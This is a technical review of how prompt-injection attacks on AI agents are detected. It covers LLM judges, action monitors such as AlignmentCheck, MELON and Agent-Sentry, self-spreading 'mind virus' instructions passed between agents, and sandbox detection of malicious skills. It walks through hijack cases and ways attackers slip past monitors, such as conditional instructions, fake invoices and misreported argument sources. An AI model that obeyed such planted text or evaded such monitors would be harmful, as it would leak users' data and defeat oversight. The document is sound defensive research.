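A developer can also ask a larger language model whether the suspect text contains an attack. This model can read the user's request and a written policy, which small text classifiers usually do not receive, and it can explain its answer. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI, applies whatever policy a developer writes. It was not designed specifically for prompt injection, but in Wang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests it cut the success rates of two kinds of attack from 22% each to 7% and 5%, without reducing task completion.

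Wang and colleagues' own detector, AgentWatcher, first reduces the amount of text that the judge has to read. When the agent is about to act, the software measures how much attention the language model paid to each token of the context while producing the action. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly one token influences the processing of another. With Aₖ as the average attention from the action to token k, the software scores every short window of w tokens by

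S(i) = (1/w) (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁ + … + Aᵢ₊w₋₁)

and picks out the highest-scoring windows, together with some text on either side. A monitor model then receives these excerpts, the user's task, the pending action and a set of rules. One rule defines an injection as text that tries to take control away from the original task, and another exempts instructions that the task requires. Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on 20,000 examples to reach the right answer and to quote the injected instruction.

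With AgentWatcher in place, 1% or less of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 71% of ordinary tasks, compared with 73% without a defence. AgentWatcher is partly an output check because it uses the agent's pending action. Its designers also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

DataSentinel gives a specially trained language model the suspect text along with a test instruction that has a known answer. If the model fails to follow the instruction, the text has probably diverted it. This method resembles testing a prompt in a sandbox and has the same weakness. On AgentDojo, 13 to 14% of attacks still succeeded with DataSentinel in place.

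The main drawback of a language-model judge is the computation it needs. Even the smaller GPT-OSS-Safeguard has about 20 billion parameters, more than two hundred times as many as the larger Prompt Guard 2, and generating an explanation for each decision adds more computation. The attack may also fool the judge.

All of these figures come from fixed sets of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had found near-zero attack success. The developer Simon Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless in security, because one successful theft of private data is enough. This is a fair objection to relying on a filter alone, but it seems too strong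 when there are other checks behind the filter, because the filter can still remove many crude attacks with little effort.

### Long documents, quoted attacks and ordinary requests

Input length is another difficulty, because an agent may read a report of many thousands of tokens in which the attack takes up one sentence. Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of attack in long government reports and asked a small language model, Qwen-3-4B, to summarise them. The attacks succeeded 86% and 89% of the time with no defence, 86% and 83% with PromptGuard, 80% and 75% with PIGuard, and 23% and 0% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard. DataSentinel also caught most of the attacks, but it disrupted so much harmless work that performance on one long-document retrieval task fell from 1.00 to 0.08.

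A developer can cut a long document into pieces and classify each one. At Prompt Guard 2's speed, classifying the 20 pieces of a 10,000-token document one after another would take about 1.8 seconds. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless documents of that length would trigger at least one.

Quoted attacks cause a different kind of false alarm. Google found that security articles may reproduce an injection word for word, and an agent researching the subject has to read such articles. But an agent might obey the quotation even if the author meant no harm. Whether the filter should flag it depends on how the agent would respond, and the text alone doesn't show that.

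Many harmless documents also contain real instructions. If the user asks an assistant to do what Alice's email requests, the assistant has to follow instructions from the email. Wang and colleagues suggest treating content as harmless when it comes from a source the user named. This prevents false alarms on Alice's requests, but it would let an attack through if someone had taken over her account.

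The hardest attacks to recognise would be ordinary requests if they came from the user. In one of Meta's test traces, a user asks an agent to buy Halloween costumes. A product search returns a planted sentence, phrased as if the user had changed their mind, asking to see the apartments saved in a rental app. The agent abandons the shopping and lists the apartments. The sentence contains no hostile wording, and a user could easily have typed it, so a classifier that receives only the text cannot tell whether it came from the user or an attacker. Meta therefore narrowed Prompt Guard's scope and added a second guard that compares the agent's actions with the user's goal.

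### Instructions that spread between agents

When agents talk to each other, an attack can arrive as part of a normal conversation. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. Earlier self-spreading attacks often relied on strings that forced a model to repeat them, or on software that automatically copied stored text. The mind viruses instead spread through ordinary messages in which one agent persuaded another to take part.

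The first experiment put six agents on a shared programming project. The researchers instructed one agent to promote a belief and limited it to sending messages. They had used a language model to write and revise these instructions, keeping the versions that spread best. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's memory file, and an agent counted as infected only if the file clearly advocated the belief. Benign beliefs, such as concern for whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents.

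The second experiment tested whether a virus could pass through a long chain of agents. After two agents exchanged messages, the software erased their conversation, so the virus survived only if the new host saved it in a file. Some viruses carried an action, from leaving a cryptocurrency advertisement in a text file to deleting the user's files or running an unknown install script. The first agent infected its partner in 61% of attempts. Agents infected later succeeded in 55% of attempts if they had saved the virus in a file that the software loads into their standing instructions, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. In the latter case, they usually failed because they never mentioned it to the next agent.

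Most infected agents used the first kind of file, so the average rate for later agents was about 50%. By Papadopoulos and colleagues' rule of thumb, a virus with that rate would keep spreading if each infected agent met more than two others.

The rewording problem appeared here even though no one was trying to evade a filter. The belief often drifted as agents restated it in their own words. After several agents, a message about dependence on the American technological ecosystem had become one about the Linux system the agents were running on. The virus kept spreading just as well, but a signature taken from the first message would probably have missed the last.

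The most durable viruses avoided this drift by telling each agent to copy the text word for word, so a signature from one infected agent could catch the copies, as with the earliest computer viruses. The texts also shared a vocabulary that a classifier could learn, and 93% of the successful ones mentioned protocols. However, the researchers traced this vocabulary largely to the habits of the language model that wrote the texts, and they found versions without it that spread well. *Thought Virus* describes an attack with no readable instruction for a filter to match. After a prompt of tokens unrelated in meaning to a bias, a single agent in a network of six spread that bias, which weakened but persisted.

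Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped the mind viruses almost completely by adding a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that warned about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". They found the warned agents immune in the chain experiment. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new viruses against it, and some warned agents convinced their infected partners to delete the virus. The warning doesn't need a list of phrases because it describes what the attack does rather than its wording. Stronger attackers might still get past it, and the researchers call for harder tests.

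Papadopoulos and colleagues regard the present risk as real but limited. Producing a virus for a particular goal takes effort, the virus may fail on other models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every action virus they tried. The experimental agents were also unusually exposed, because most had no task to do and could edit their own standing instructions. When the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same methods failed to produce a virus that spread through posts alone. On the real Moltbook they found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. Attackers also have easier options, because they can flood Moltbook with posts, and in most current teams of programming agents, compromising one agent is enough to reach the shared machine. The researchers expect mind viruses to become more attractive if companies give valuable permissions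 to specialised agents that an outsider can reach only through other agents.

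## How can a monitor tell from an agent's actions that something is wrong?

A stranger can word the email in thousands of ways, but gains nothing until the agent sends the forty messages. A monitor can therefore ignore the wording and check the send call. Because a mail assistant also sends mail as part of its job, the monitor needs a standard for judging the call. Developers have used four standards: a written list of what the agent may do, a model of what it normally does, the user's request, and a test of what caused the action.

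### Written rules

A written rule is a condition that ordinary software checks before it runs a tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists what such a check can establish for a tool that can do serious damage: whether the agent may use the tool, whether the user intended the action, whether the arguments are well formed, whether sensitive values came from trusted sources, and whether the action breaks a policy. The hijacked call s_3 passes some of these tests, since the assistant has permission to send mail and the stranger's address is valid. It fails the source test because the address came from the body of an email.

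A developer could write the rule for the mail assistant as

allow send(r, m) only if r ∈ U ∪ C

where r is the recipient, m the message, U the set of addresses in the user's request, and C the user's contacts. The stranger's address is in neither set, so the software refuses the call. This takes no model call and almost no time. It works if the developer can list the legitimate recipients in advance and an attacker has nothing to gain from mail to anyone on the list.

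The second condition often fails. CaMeL, a defence that controls which data may flow into which call, requires recipients to come from the user and to have permission to read everything in the message. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker could leave the recipient unchanged and have the agent add a phishing advertisement to an email the user asked for, which the rule would allow.

Rules can also cover the order of calls, which a monitor can't check by looking at the pending call alone. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a framework that enforces such rules while the model is writing a call, steering the model towards a call that complies. For the inbox, a developer might require the user's confirmation before the agent sends mail to a new address in any session where it has read mail from outside the company. That rule would stop s_3 without restricting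 sessions in which the agent has read no outside mail.

The evidence on false alarms comes from tests of Progent, a system in which developers write rules in a special-purpose language. *Agent-Sentry* compares it with a rival method on 5,380 recorded traces from seven agents. Progent blocked 97.7% of the successful injections but also 30.8% of the harmless traces. On traces from the original AgentDojo tasks and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it blocked 88.4% of the successful injections and 6.3% of the harmless traces. The rival's developers ran these tests and had to write Progent's rules themselves, so more careful rules might do better.

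One case from that comparison explains much of the loss. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email lily.white@gmail.com. In another, the user asks it to delete a calendar event, and a planted instruction tells it to send text written by the attacker to the same address. A list of permitted recipients that includes this address lets the attack through, while one that omits it blocks the legitimate emails.

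Developers can apply fixed patterns to an agent's output too. CodeShield, the third guard in LlamaFirewall, searches the code an agent writes for known insecure constructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe an agent that copies a popular database query from the web. The query inserts user input directly into a command, so anyone who later uses the program could rewrite the command. No attacker planted the query, so an input filter would have no reason to flag it, but CodeShield rejects the resulting code. About 90% of inputs need only a first scan of roughly 60 milliseconds, and the rest get a slower analysis of about 300 milliseconds. On hand-labelled code samples, 50 for each programming language, CodeShield's precision was 96% and its recall 79%. Output patterns also miss variants, because a model can write the same flaw in many ways.

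### Models of normal behaviour

If developers can't list everything an agent may do, they can record harmless runs and derive the limits from those, as Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues did for Unix programs. This assumes that the agent has a limited range of jobs, that the recorded runs cover most of them, and that attacks differ from those runs.

The simplest such model is an automaton, a diagram of states with an arrow for each call that may come next. Suppose the mail assistant's recorded runs contain only three patterns:

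- read inbox, write summary
- read inbox, search mail, write summary
- read inbox, send mail, write summary

The automaton built from these has no arrow from "search mail" to "send mail", so it flags the hijacked session at s_3. But if one user had once asked the assistant to find an invoice and forward it to a colleague, the automaton would have that arrow, and the order of calls would no longer reveal the attack.

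Abbasi and colleagues describe Praetor as an automaton that also has guards on the parameters of each call, based on embeddings, which are vectors like those inside a trained classifier. In outline, a guard of this kind compares the arguments u of the new call with the arguments u₁, …, u_n recorded for the same step, and raises an alarm if even the closest is too far away:

max over i of cos(φ(u), φ(uᵢ)) < θ

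Here φ turns arguments into vectors, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The vector for forty private messages sent to an outside address should be far from the vector for one invoice sent to a colleague. The guard probably works better for message text than for addresses, because an address carries little meaning. Following the automaton takes no language-model call, though the guard needs an embedding model. A user who asks for a new combination of steps, such as finding last year's contract and sending it to a new lawyer, would set off a false alarm.

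Of the eleven evaluations of trace detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Praetor's included adaptive attackers. It reported how often attacks succeeded, how often harmless tasks failed, and the delay. It also tested how the detector coped with change by replacing 20% of the tools, but only in harmless traffic. The harmless traces came from one benchmark, ToolBench, and the attacks from another, ASB, so a detector can score well partly by recognising which benchmark a trace came from. The results would be stronger evidence if both kinds of trace came from the same agents.

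Agent-Sentry models where values come from as well as the order of calls. It adds fields to each tool's description in which the agent must state the source of every argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these fields before the tool runs. It treats an email as an untrusted source because strangers can write one.

The software then checks each call that has an outside effect, in up to three stages. It does not check s_2, which is a search and has no outside effect.

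1. A decision-tree classifier called XGBoost uses 17 features of the call and its history to estimate the probability p that the call is malicious. The features include the preceding tools, the share of arguments from each type of source, and whether a value that the agent attributes to a trusted source appears word for word in an untrusted text. The software allows the call if p < 0.33, blocks it if p ≥ 0.66, and otherwise goes on to the next stage.
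2. A lookup compares sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, with values from earlier harmless runs. The call passes if the values are familiar and came from trusted sources.
3. A language model decides the remaining cases. It receives the user's request, the call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls, and a short excerpt from any untrusted text that supplied a value. It looks for values that came from a command in the text instead of from its ordinary content.

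At s_3, the classifier would either block the call or give an uncertain result. The lookup could not approve the address, which was unfamiliar and came from an email. The language model would then be given the request, which was for a summary, and the source of the address, which was an order to forward mail. That should be enough to block the call.

In cross-validation on the 5,380 traces, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of successful injections and wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless traces. The classifier alone settled 96.1% of decisions, and 3.1% reached the language model. Each use of the language model took 1.2 seconds, but the average delay was about 0.07 seconds per trace.

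The language model alone did about as well with a carefully tuned prompt, blocking 95.4% of injections and letting 98.0% of harmless traces through. With an untuned prompt, it blocked 75.5% and let 82.0% through. On this benchmark, the first two stages mainly save time and make the result less dependent on the prompt.

The false-positive rate rose sharply on other tasks. When the developers fitted Agent-Sentry to their own benchmark and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it still blocked 90.9% of injections, but it also blocked 35.6% of harmless traces. A typical AgentDojo request is to read a file of payments and pay the bill, so the account number comes entirely from an untrusted file, as it would in an attack. Agent-Sentry may wrongly block harmless actions such as a first-time payment to a new supplier.

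*Agent-Sentry* claims more favourable figures in its abstract, with 94.3% of injections blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. These come from a version that uses hand-written tests instead of the classifier. The developers fitted this version to the same traces they tested it on, arguing that this matches the information rule-based rivals receive. When they held back some traces for testing, it blocked 93.2% of injections and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs, which is a better guide to new tasks.

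Agent-Sentry was much less sensitive to the wording of the attack. It blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of the successful attacks in each of three formats for the planted instructions, including a bare "TODO" followed by the attacker's goal. This supports the main argument for watching actions, although three fixed formats are a weak test and two of them produced fewer than eighty successful attacks each.

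An attacker could still copy the normal pattern. A fake invoice with the attacker's account number contains no suspicious command and leads to an ordinary payment. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where its values came from, and a hijacked agent may misreport this. The word-for-word comparison in the first stage catches some false reports, but not those about values the agent has rephrased.

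Other detectors fit different models to traces. TraceAegis, as Abbasi and colleagues summarise it, combines a hierarchy of rules with behavioural constraints that a language model writes. DriftNet turns each step into an embedding and uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge the sequence. MCPShield tests graph networks, which learn from the connections between steps, as well as older classifiers. *ProbGuard* (2025) models behaviour as a Markov chain, in which each state has a fixed probability of leading to each of the others. This gives a way to estimate danger in advance:

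risk(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · risk(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and an unsafe state has a risk of 1. If 30% of similar sessions went from the broad mailbox search at s_2 to an unsafe state, the monitor could step in then instead of waiting for s_3. The published experiments used household-style embodied agents and autonomous driving, so they don't establish how well this would work for mail.

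### Asking whether an action serves the request

AlignmentCheck, the action monitor in LlamaFirewall, gives a language model the user's request and has it judge whether the agent's latest action is consistent with that request. This accounts for what the particular user wants, which a profile of past sessions cannot show. The method assumes that a hijacked agent will do something clearly unrelated to the request, and that a general-purpose language model can recognise this without training on the agent's tools.

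After each action, the software collects the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier reasoning and calls, and the new action with its arguments. It then prompts a model to judge whether the new action pursues a goal the user did not set. An unrelated action counts as misaligned only if it has some effect, and an action loosely related to the request does not count. If the case is unclear, the model should treat the action as acceptable. The model writes a short explanation and then a verdict of true or false.

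In the inbox session, reading the unread mail clearly serves the request. Searching the last thirty days is odd, but it still concerns the user's mail, so the monitor would probably give it the benefit of the doubt. Sending forty messages to an outside address has an obvious effect and is unrelated to writing a summary, so the verdict on s_3 should be "true".

AlignmentCheck receives the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic's action check does not, but neither receives the text of tool results. Chennabasappa and colleagues include the reasoning because agents often state their motives in it, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. But an agent may also repeat the attacker's words in its reasoning, which exposes the monitor to them. Meta suggests running Prompt Guard 2 over the reasoning first, but that would catch only explicit jailbreak phrases.

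Meta tested AlignmentCheck on 600 simulated smartphone tasks, half of them with planted instructions. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judging model, it detected more than 83% of hijacks at a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Smaller models raised many more false alarms. In the shopping session where the agent abandoned its Halloween order to list saved apartments, all six Llama models gave the correct verdict. But the smallest model's explanation cited faults in the agent's product search, so its correct verdict may have been luck.

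The AgentDojo replay that measured Prompt Guard 2 also covered AlignmentCheck and the two guards together.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (input classifier) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (action check) | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped about 84% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also flagged nearly one in ten of the harmless runs that had completed their task, compared with about one in seventy for the classifier. AlignmentCheck's false-positive rate on Meta's own tasks was much lower, at 2.5%.

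Using both guards helped less than it would have if their misses were independent. The classifier missed about 43% of the successful attacks, and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. With independent misses, both guards would miss 0.43 × 0.16 ≈ 7% of these attacks, leaving a success rate of 1.2%. The actual rate was 1.75%, so some attacks were hard for both guards to catch.

The scoring somewhat overstates the action check's performance, because a flag counted as a successful defence even if it came after the harmful call. All the attacks also used one template. Abbasi and colleagues independently tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo with different judging models, and it again ranked hijacked traces well above harmless ones.

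AlignmentCheck calls a large model once per step. In a sample trace that Meta published, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. At that speed, the checks would add about two minutes to a hundred-step session. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend the full check for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions, and suggest triggering it only when the stakes are high.

A false alarm is likely when a user asks the assistant to do whatever Alice's email requests. If Alice asks for a meeting room and a catering order, the catering order may look like something the user did not ask for, because the monitor never receives her email. An attacker can also avoid detection by asking for something close to the user's task. If the user wants a report emailed to the finance team, one extra recipient may look like part of the job.

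### Testing what caused an action

If the stranger's email caused the agent to forward the messages, the agent should still try to forward them when the user has asked for something else entirely. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this idea into a test. They expect a hijacked agent's next action A to depend almost only on the tool results O, and hardly at all on the user's task T or the agent's earlier actions H:

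P(A | T, H, O) ≈ P(A | O)

In a harmless session the request matters, so removing it should change what the agent does.

At each step, MELON runs the agent's model twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a neutral prompt: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." For this second, masked run, MELON also removes the record of earlier actions and supplies all the tool results so far as a single text. It compares the tool calls that the model proposes in the masked run, without carrying them out, with the calls in the normal run. If a call from one run and a call from the other have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8, MELON stops the agent.

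In the inbox session, the masked run receives the twelve emails and the neutral prompt. Eleven emails need only a summary, but the twelfth tells the model to search the mailbox and forward what it finds, so the model proposes a search. Because the normal run proposes the same search at s_2, MELON raises an alarm before any mail leaves the account. If the agent had ignored the instruction in the twelfth email, the normal run would not have proposed the search, and MELON would have let it finish the summary.

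The agent doesn't always follow an attack at the same time in both runs. In the normal run it may finish the user's job first, but in the masked run it has no other job, so it follows the attack at once. MELON therefore keeps every tool call from earlier masked runs and compares each new call with all of them. It compares tool calls instead of complete replies because the surrounding text usually differs between runs. When Zhu and colleagues compared complete replies, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 17%.

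In tests on 629 AgentDojo attack cases with four styles of planted instruction, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2% for agents running on GPT-4o, from 15.8% to 1.0% on o3-mini, and from 28.5% to 1.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. Under attack, the GPT-4o agent completed 69% of user tasks with no defence, 59% with MELON, and 21% with a detector that used GPT-4o to check whether a tool result contained an attack. Completion was lowest with the detector because it stopped the agent even when the agent would have ignored the attack.

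MELON raised false alarms on nine harmless tasks, a rate of 9.3%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. The masked run also carries out the list, so its calls match those of the normal run. Zhu and colleagues argue that the risk is real because anyone who can edit the page controls the agent. That is reasonable for a public web page, but a user with a private to-do list would still consider the alarm a mistake.

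The masked run roughly doubles the number of model calls. Both runs can proceed at the same time, so most of the extra delay comes from computing the embeddings.

Zhu and colleagues call the defence provable because they also derive a bound for a version with n different neutral prompts:

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

where θ is the alarm threshold and μ the average similarity between the two runs in harmless sessions. With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, this gives e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. (Zhu and colleagues print a figure about half as large, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The bound requires the hundred comparisons to be independent, but they would all use the same model on the same emails. It also requires μ to be below the threshold. For the to-do list, every neutral prompt that lets the model follow instructions would produce matching calls, and a hundred prompts would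 agree on the same false alarm. The bound therefore says little about the errors MELON actually makes.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed and found that 73% worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the agent reused information it already had in the normal run but called a tool to fetch it in the masked run. The rest involved invented information or calls to tools that didn't exist. An attacker who knows how MELON works might also write an instruction that applies only if the user has asked for a summary of unread mail, so that the agent has no reason to follow it in the masked run.

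AgentWatcher instead looks for the cause by following attention weights from the action back to the text. By default, it selects three short windows and keeps 150 tokens before and 50 after each, so the monitor reads about 630 tokens however long the emails are. A small open model can calculate the attention weights, so the method can protect agents whose own model can't be inspected.

For s_3, the selected passages should include the stranger's instruction. The monitor receives these passages along with the request for a summary and the pending send call. Its rules cover instructions to do things beyond the task and instructions to send out money or data, and both apply here. The method assumes that the attack is among the passages with the most attention and that someone can describe an attack in general terms.

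Wang and colleagues also tested it on benchmarks other than AgentDojo. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, it cut attack success from 31% to 2% without reducing completed tasks. On InjecAgent's basic attacks, it cut the rate from 24% to 4%. On AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of the harmless tasks. They say that harmless instructions in AgentDyn are hard to tell from malicious ones. They report completed tasks instead of a false-positive rate per trace, so the result is not directly comparable with MELON's 9.3%.

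A check takes 8.2 seconds on an A100, which is too slow to run at every step of most sessions. Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky calls, such as shell commands or access to credentials. In the inbox session, the monitor would then check s_3 but perhaps not s_2.

The attention step contributes less than the design suggests. Without it, the monitor read the full context, and attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded at most 1% of the time, while the agent completed 70% of harmless tasks instead of 71%. The step made some difference in a few tests with long documents, but most of the protection seems to come from the rules and the monitor model. High attention also doesn't prove that a passage caused an action. MELON changes what the model reads and checks whether the action changes, while AgentWatcher only measures which passages the model attended to.

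AgentWatcher's rules can also produce false alarms. One rule treats text as an injection if it explicitly calls attention to particular information, and another does the same for text that sends the reader to an outside website. Suppose the user asks for a summary to send to the team lead, and a colleague's email begins "Attention: before you reply, note that the deadline has moved", with a link to the new schedule. The email is ordinary, but a monitor that applied the rules literally would stop the summary.

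Tracing can also help after another monitor has raised an alarm. *AgentTracer* (2026) starts from a suspicious call and reconstructs which earlier calls led to it, checking each against the user's intent. On recorded attacks averaging four tool calls, it located the injection's entry point in 94% of cases. In the inbox example, this would let an analyst trace the outgoing mail at s_3 back to the stranger's email in s_1, then search other accounts for the same message.

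### Which monitors still read the input

Several of these methods combine the input and output approaches, in different ways.

| Method | How it uses the text of tool results | Can it flag an attack that the agent ignores? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient rule | Not at all | No |
| Agent-Sentry | The classifier stage searches it for argument values; the language model reads short excerpts | No |
| AlignmentCheck | Not directly, though the agent's reasoning may repeat it | No |
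| MELON | The masked run reads all of it, but only tool calls decide the result | No |
| AgentWatcher | The monitor reads selected passages and looks for an attack in them | Yes |

AgentWatcher is an input detector that uses the agent's action to decide where in the input to look. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the monitor reported a planted instruction to transfer money, although the agent's pending call only looked up a date. Reporting such instructions helps find attackers, but it can interrupt an agent that was not going to follow them.

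Trained detectors may depend on input text even when their developers did not intend it. In Abbasi and colleagues' reimplementation of DriftNet, each step includes the full result of the call, including any planted instruction, so the detector can learn the wording of a benchmark's attacks instead of the behaviour that follows them. Leaving the text out does not entirely remove the problem. The MCPShield researchers found that AUROC was up to 25.8 points higher when the data was split randomly, which let the same tasks appear in training and testing, than when the tasks were kept separate. They traced the difference to features such as the tool's name, a code computed from its arguments and the length of its response, which together acted as a signature of particular tasks.

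## Does watching effects catch what scanning the text misses?

Researchers have run both kinds of detector on the same malicious agent skills, which allows a fairly direct comparison. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job, such as filling in PDF forms. A scanner can examine the package before anyone uses it, while a sandbox records what happens when an agent runs it.

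### What a skill is and what it can reach

Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation describes a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file and, optionally, scripts, templates and further instructions. At startup, the agent receives only the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens. It reads SKILL.md when a user's request matches the description, and opens the other files only if the task calls for them. It runs the scripts through a command shell and receives their output, but the code itself never enters its context.

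The agent trusts a skill's instructions and runs the skill's scripts with its own privileges, so a script can open any file the agent can. In Claude Code, a skill also has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Anthropic therefore advises users to treat a skill like installed software and to use only skills from trusted sources. A monitor that reads only tool calls gets little information about what a script does, because the call may contain only a command to run validate.py.

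Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *MalSkillBench* that one public marketplace, SkillsMP, offers over 1.6 million skills from strangers. They also collected 703 malicious skills from another marketplace, ClawHub. Of these, 607 advertised an ordinary job but required the user or agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first. One posed as a Google Workspace skill, and its instructions told the agent to download a program from an outside address and run it.

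### How scanners judge a skill

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, surveyed nine skill scanners, all static. Five rely on patterns alone. Most of these search for suspicious commands or code, while one checks what the code can do against the permissions the skill declares. A sixth scanner asks a language model for a verdict on the files. The other three, including Cisco's Skill Scanner, combine patterns with a language model.

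Harmless and malicious skills often take the same steps, which makes them hard to tell apart. A skill that publishes a website has a good reason to read an access token and contact a server, but a skill that formats text does not. Pattern matching can detect these steps, but judging whether they are appropriate requires some understanding of what the skill is supposed to do.

Guo and colleagues tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they treated as harmless. A language model had written most of the malicious ones, and the researchers kept only those that caused harm when run in a sandbox.

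| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Patterns and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Patterns | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Patterns and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

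Adding a language model greatly raised recall, but the best scanner still flagged almost a quarter of the popular skills. VirusTotal rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the attacks. It did catch 87.9% of the 703 real-world skills, because most of them delivered recognisable malware. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, so the attacks were repetitive.

Filters built for prompt injection were poor at detecting malicious skills. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 26% of the malicious skills and 31% of the harmless ones, so a flag was, if anything, a weak sign that the skill was safe. A malicious skill doesn't need the jailbreak phrases that this classifier targets.

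In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps with malicious tools, which are programs that an agent calls directly. They tested detectors on 1,300 such tools, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, and on harmless tools from 1,147 public code repositories. The rates below pool results across all kinds of harm and all repositories.

| Detector | Malicious tools caught | Harmless repositories flagged |
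|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 0.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 41% | 38% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 36% |
| Any of these, or either of two general code checkers | 74% | 66% |

VirusTotal also missed nearly all of a second set, in which Hu and colleagues had added malicious code to real tools. The three scanners designed for agents performed unevenly. Cisco's caught 95% of the tools that sent the user's prompt to a remote server, but only 3% of those that searched the disk for stored credentials. AI-Infra-Guard did much worse than in Guo and colleagues' test, so a scanner's results on one collection are a poor guide to its results on another. Hu and colleagues did not test a sandbox, so their results show how much static scanners miss, but not whether running the tools would have caught it.

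### Following a stolen credential

Ji and colleagues built a detector, SkillDetonate, to answer that question for skills. It has an ordinary agent use the skill in a sandbox and records what happens at the operating-system level, ignoring the agent's own opinion of the skill. It then applies two rules. Under the confidentiality rule, data from sensitive files, such as stored passwords and keys, must not reach an outside address that isn't on an approved list. Under the integrity rule, the skill may write only to approved folders and may not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source.

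The confidentiality rule is the harder one to enforce, because the software has to track a secret even after a script has encoded it or the agent has put it in a sentence. SkillDetonate uses data markers to do this. For example, a skill advertised as a code formatter might contain instructions for the agent to read a file of access keys, which then leave the machine in a compressed file.

1. The agent tries to open the key file. A layer between the sandbox and its files intercepts the request and returns a label, #data1, in place of the contents. SkillDetonate records that #data1 stands for a sensitive file. The agent never receives the real keys.
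2. The label is now in the agent's context. Because it is newly made up, any later text that contains it must derive from that one read.
3. The agent writes the label to a temporary file, and SkillDetonate marks the file.
4. A script opens the temporary file, compresses it and writes the result to a second file. The label is no longer readable there, but SkillDetonate has a record of which process read and wrote which file. The script's process read a marked file, so SkillDetonate marks the second file too.
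5. Another process reads the second file and sends it to a server that is not on the approved list. SkillDetonate reports a breach of confidentiality and classes the skill as malicious.

If M is the set of marked files and processes, and A the list of approved addresses, steps 3 to 5 follow a simple scheme:

- if a process p reads a file in M, add p to M
- if a process p in M writes a file g, add g to M
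- if a process p in M sends data to an address outside A, raise an alert

The scheme ignores what the files contain, so encoding or encrypting the data does not hide it, but it can also mark files with nothing secret in them. If a program reads a key to log in to a service and then writes an ordinary report, the report is marked, and sending it to a new address would set off an alarm. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the approved list, which has to include the services that legitimate skills use. A thief who sent the data through one of those services would not break the rule.

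Some skills write further instructions for the agent while they run. SkillDetonate passes these instructions to the agent in the same session so that it can record their effects too.

### What the test found

Ji and colleagues used SkillJect, a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, and 622 of the real-world skills that Guo and colleagues had collected. They compared SkillDetonate with the Cisco scanner and with a plain agent that examined each skill and answered whether it was malicious. These are the results on unaltered skills, with the average cost in time:

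| Detector | Benchmark attacks caught | Real-world attacks caught | Harmless skills flagged | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 s |
| Plain agent | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 s |
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 s |

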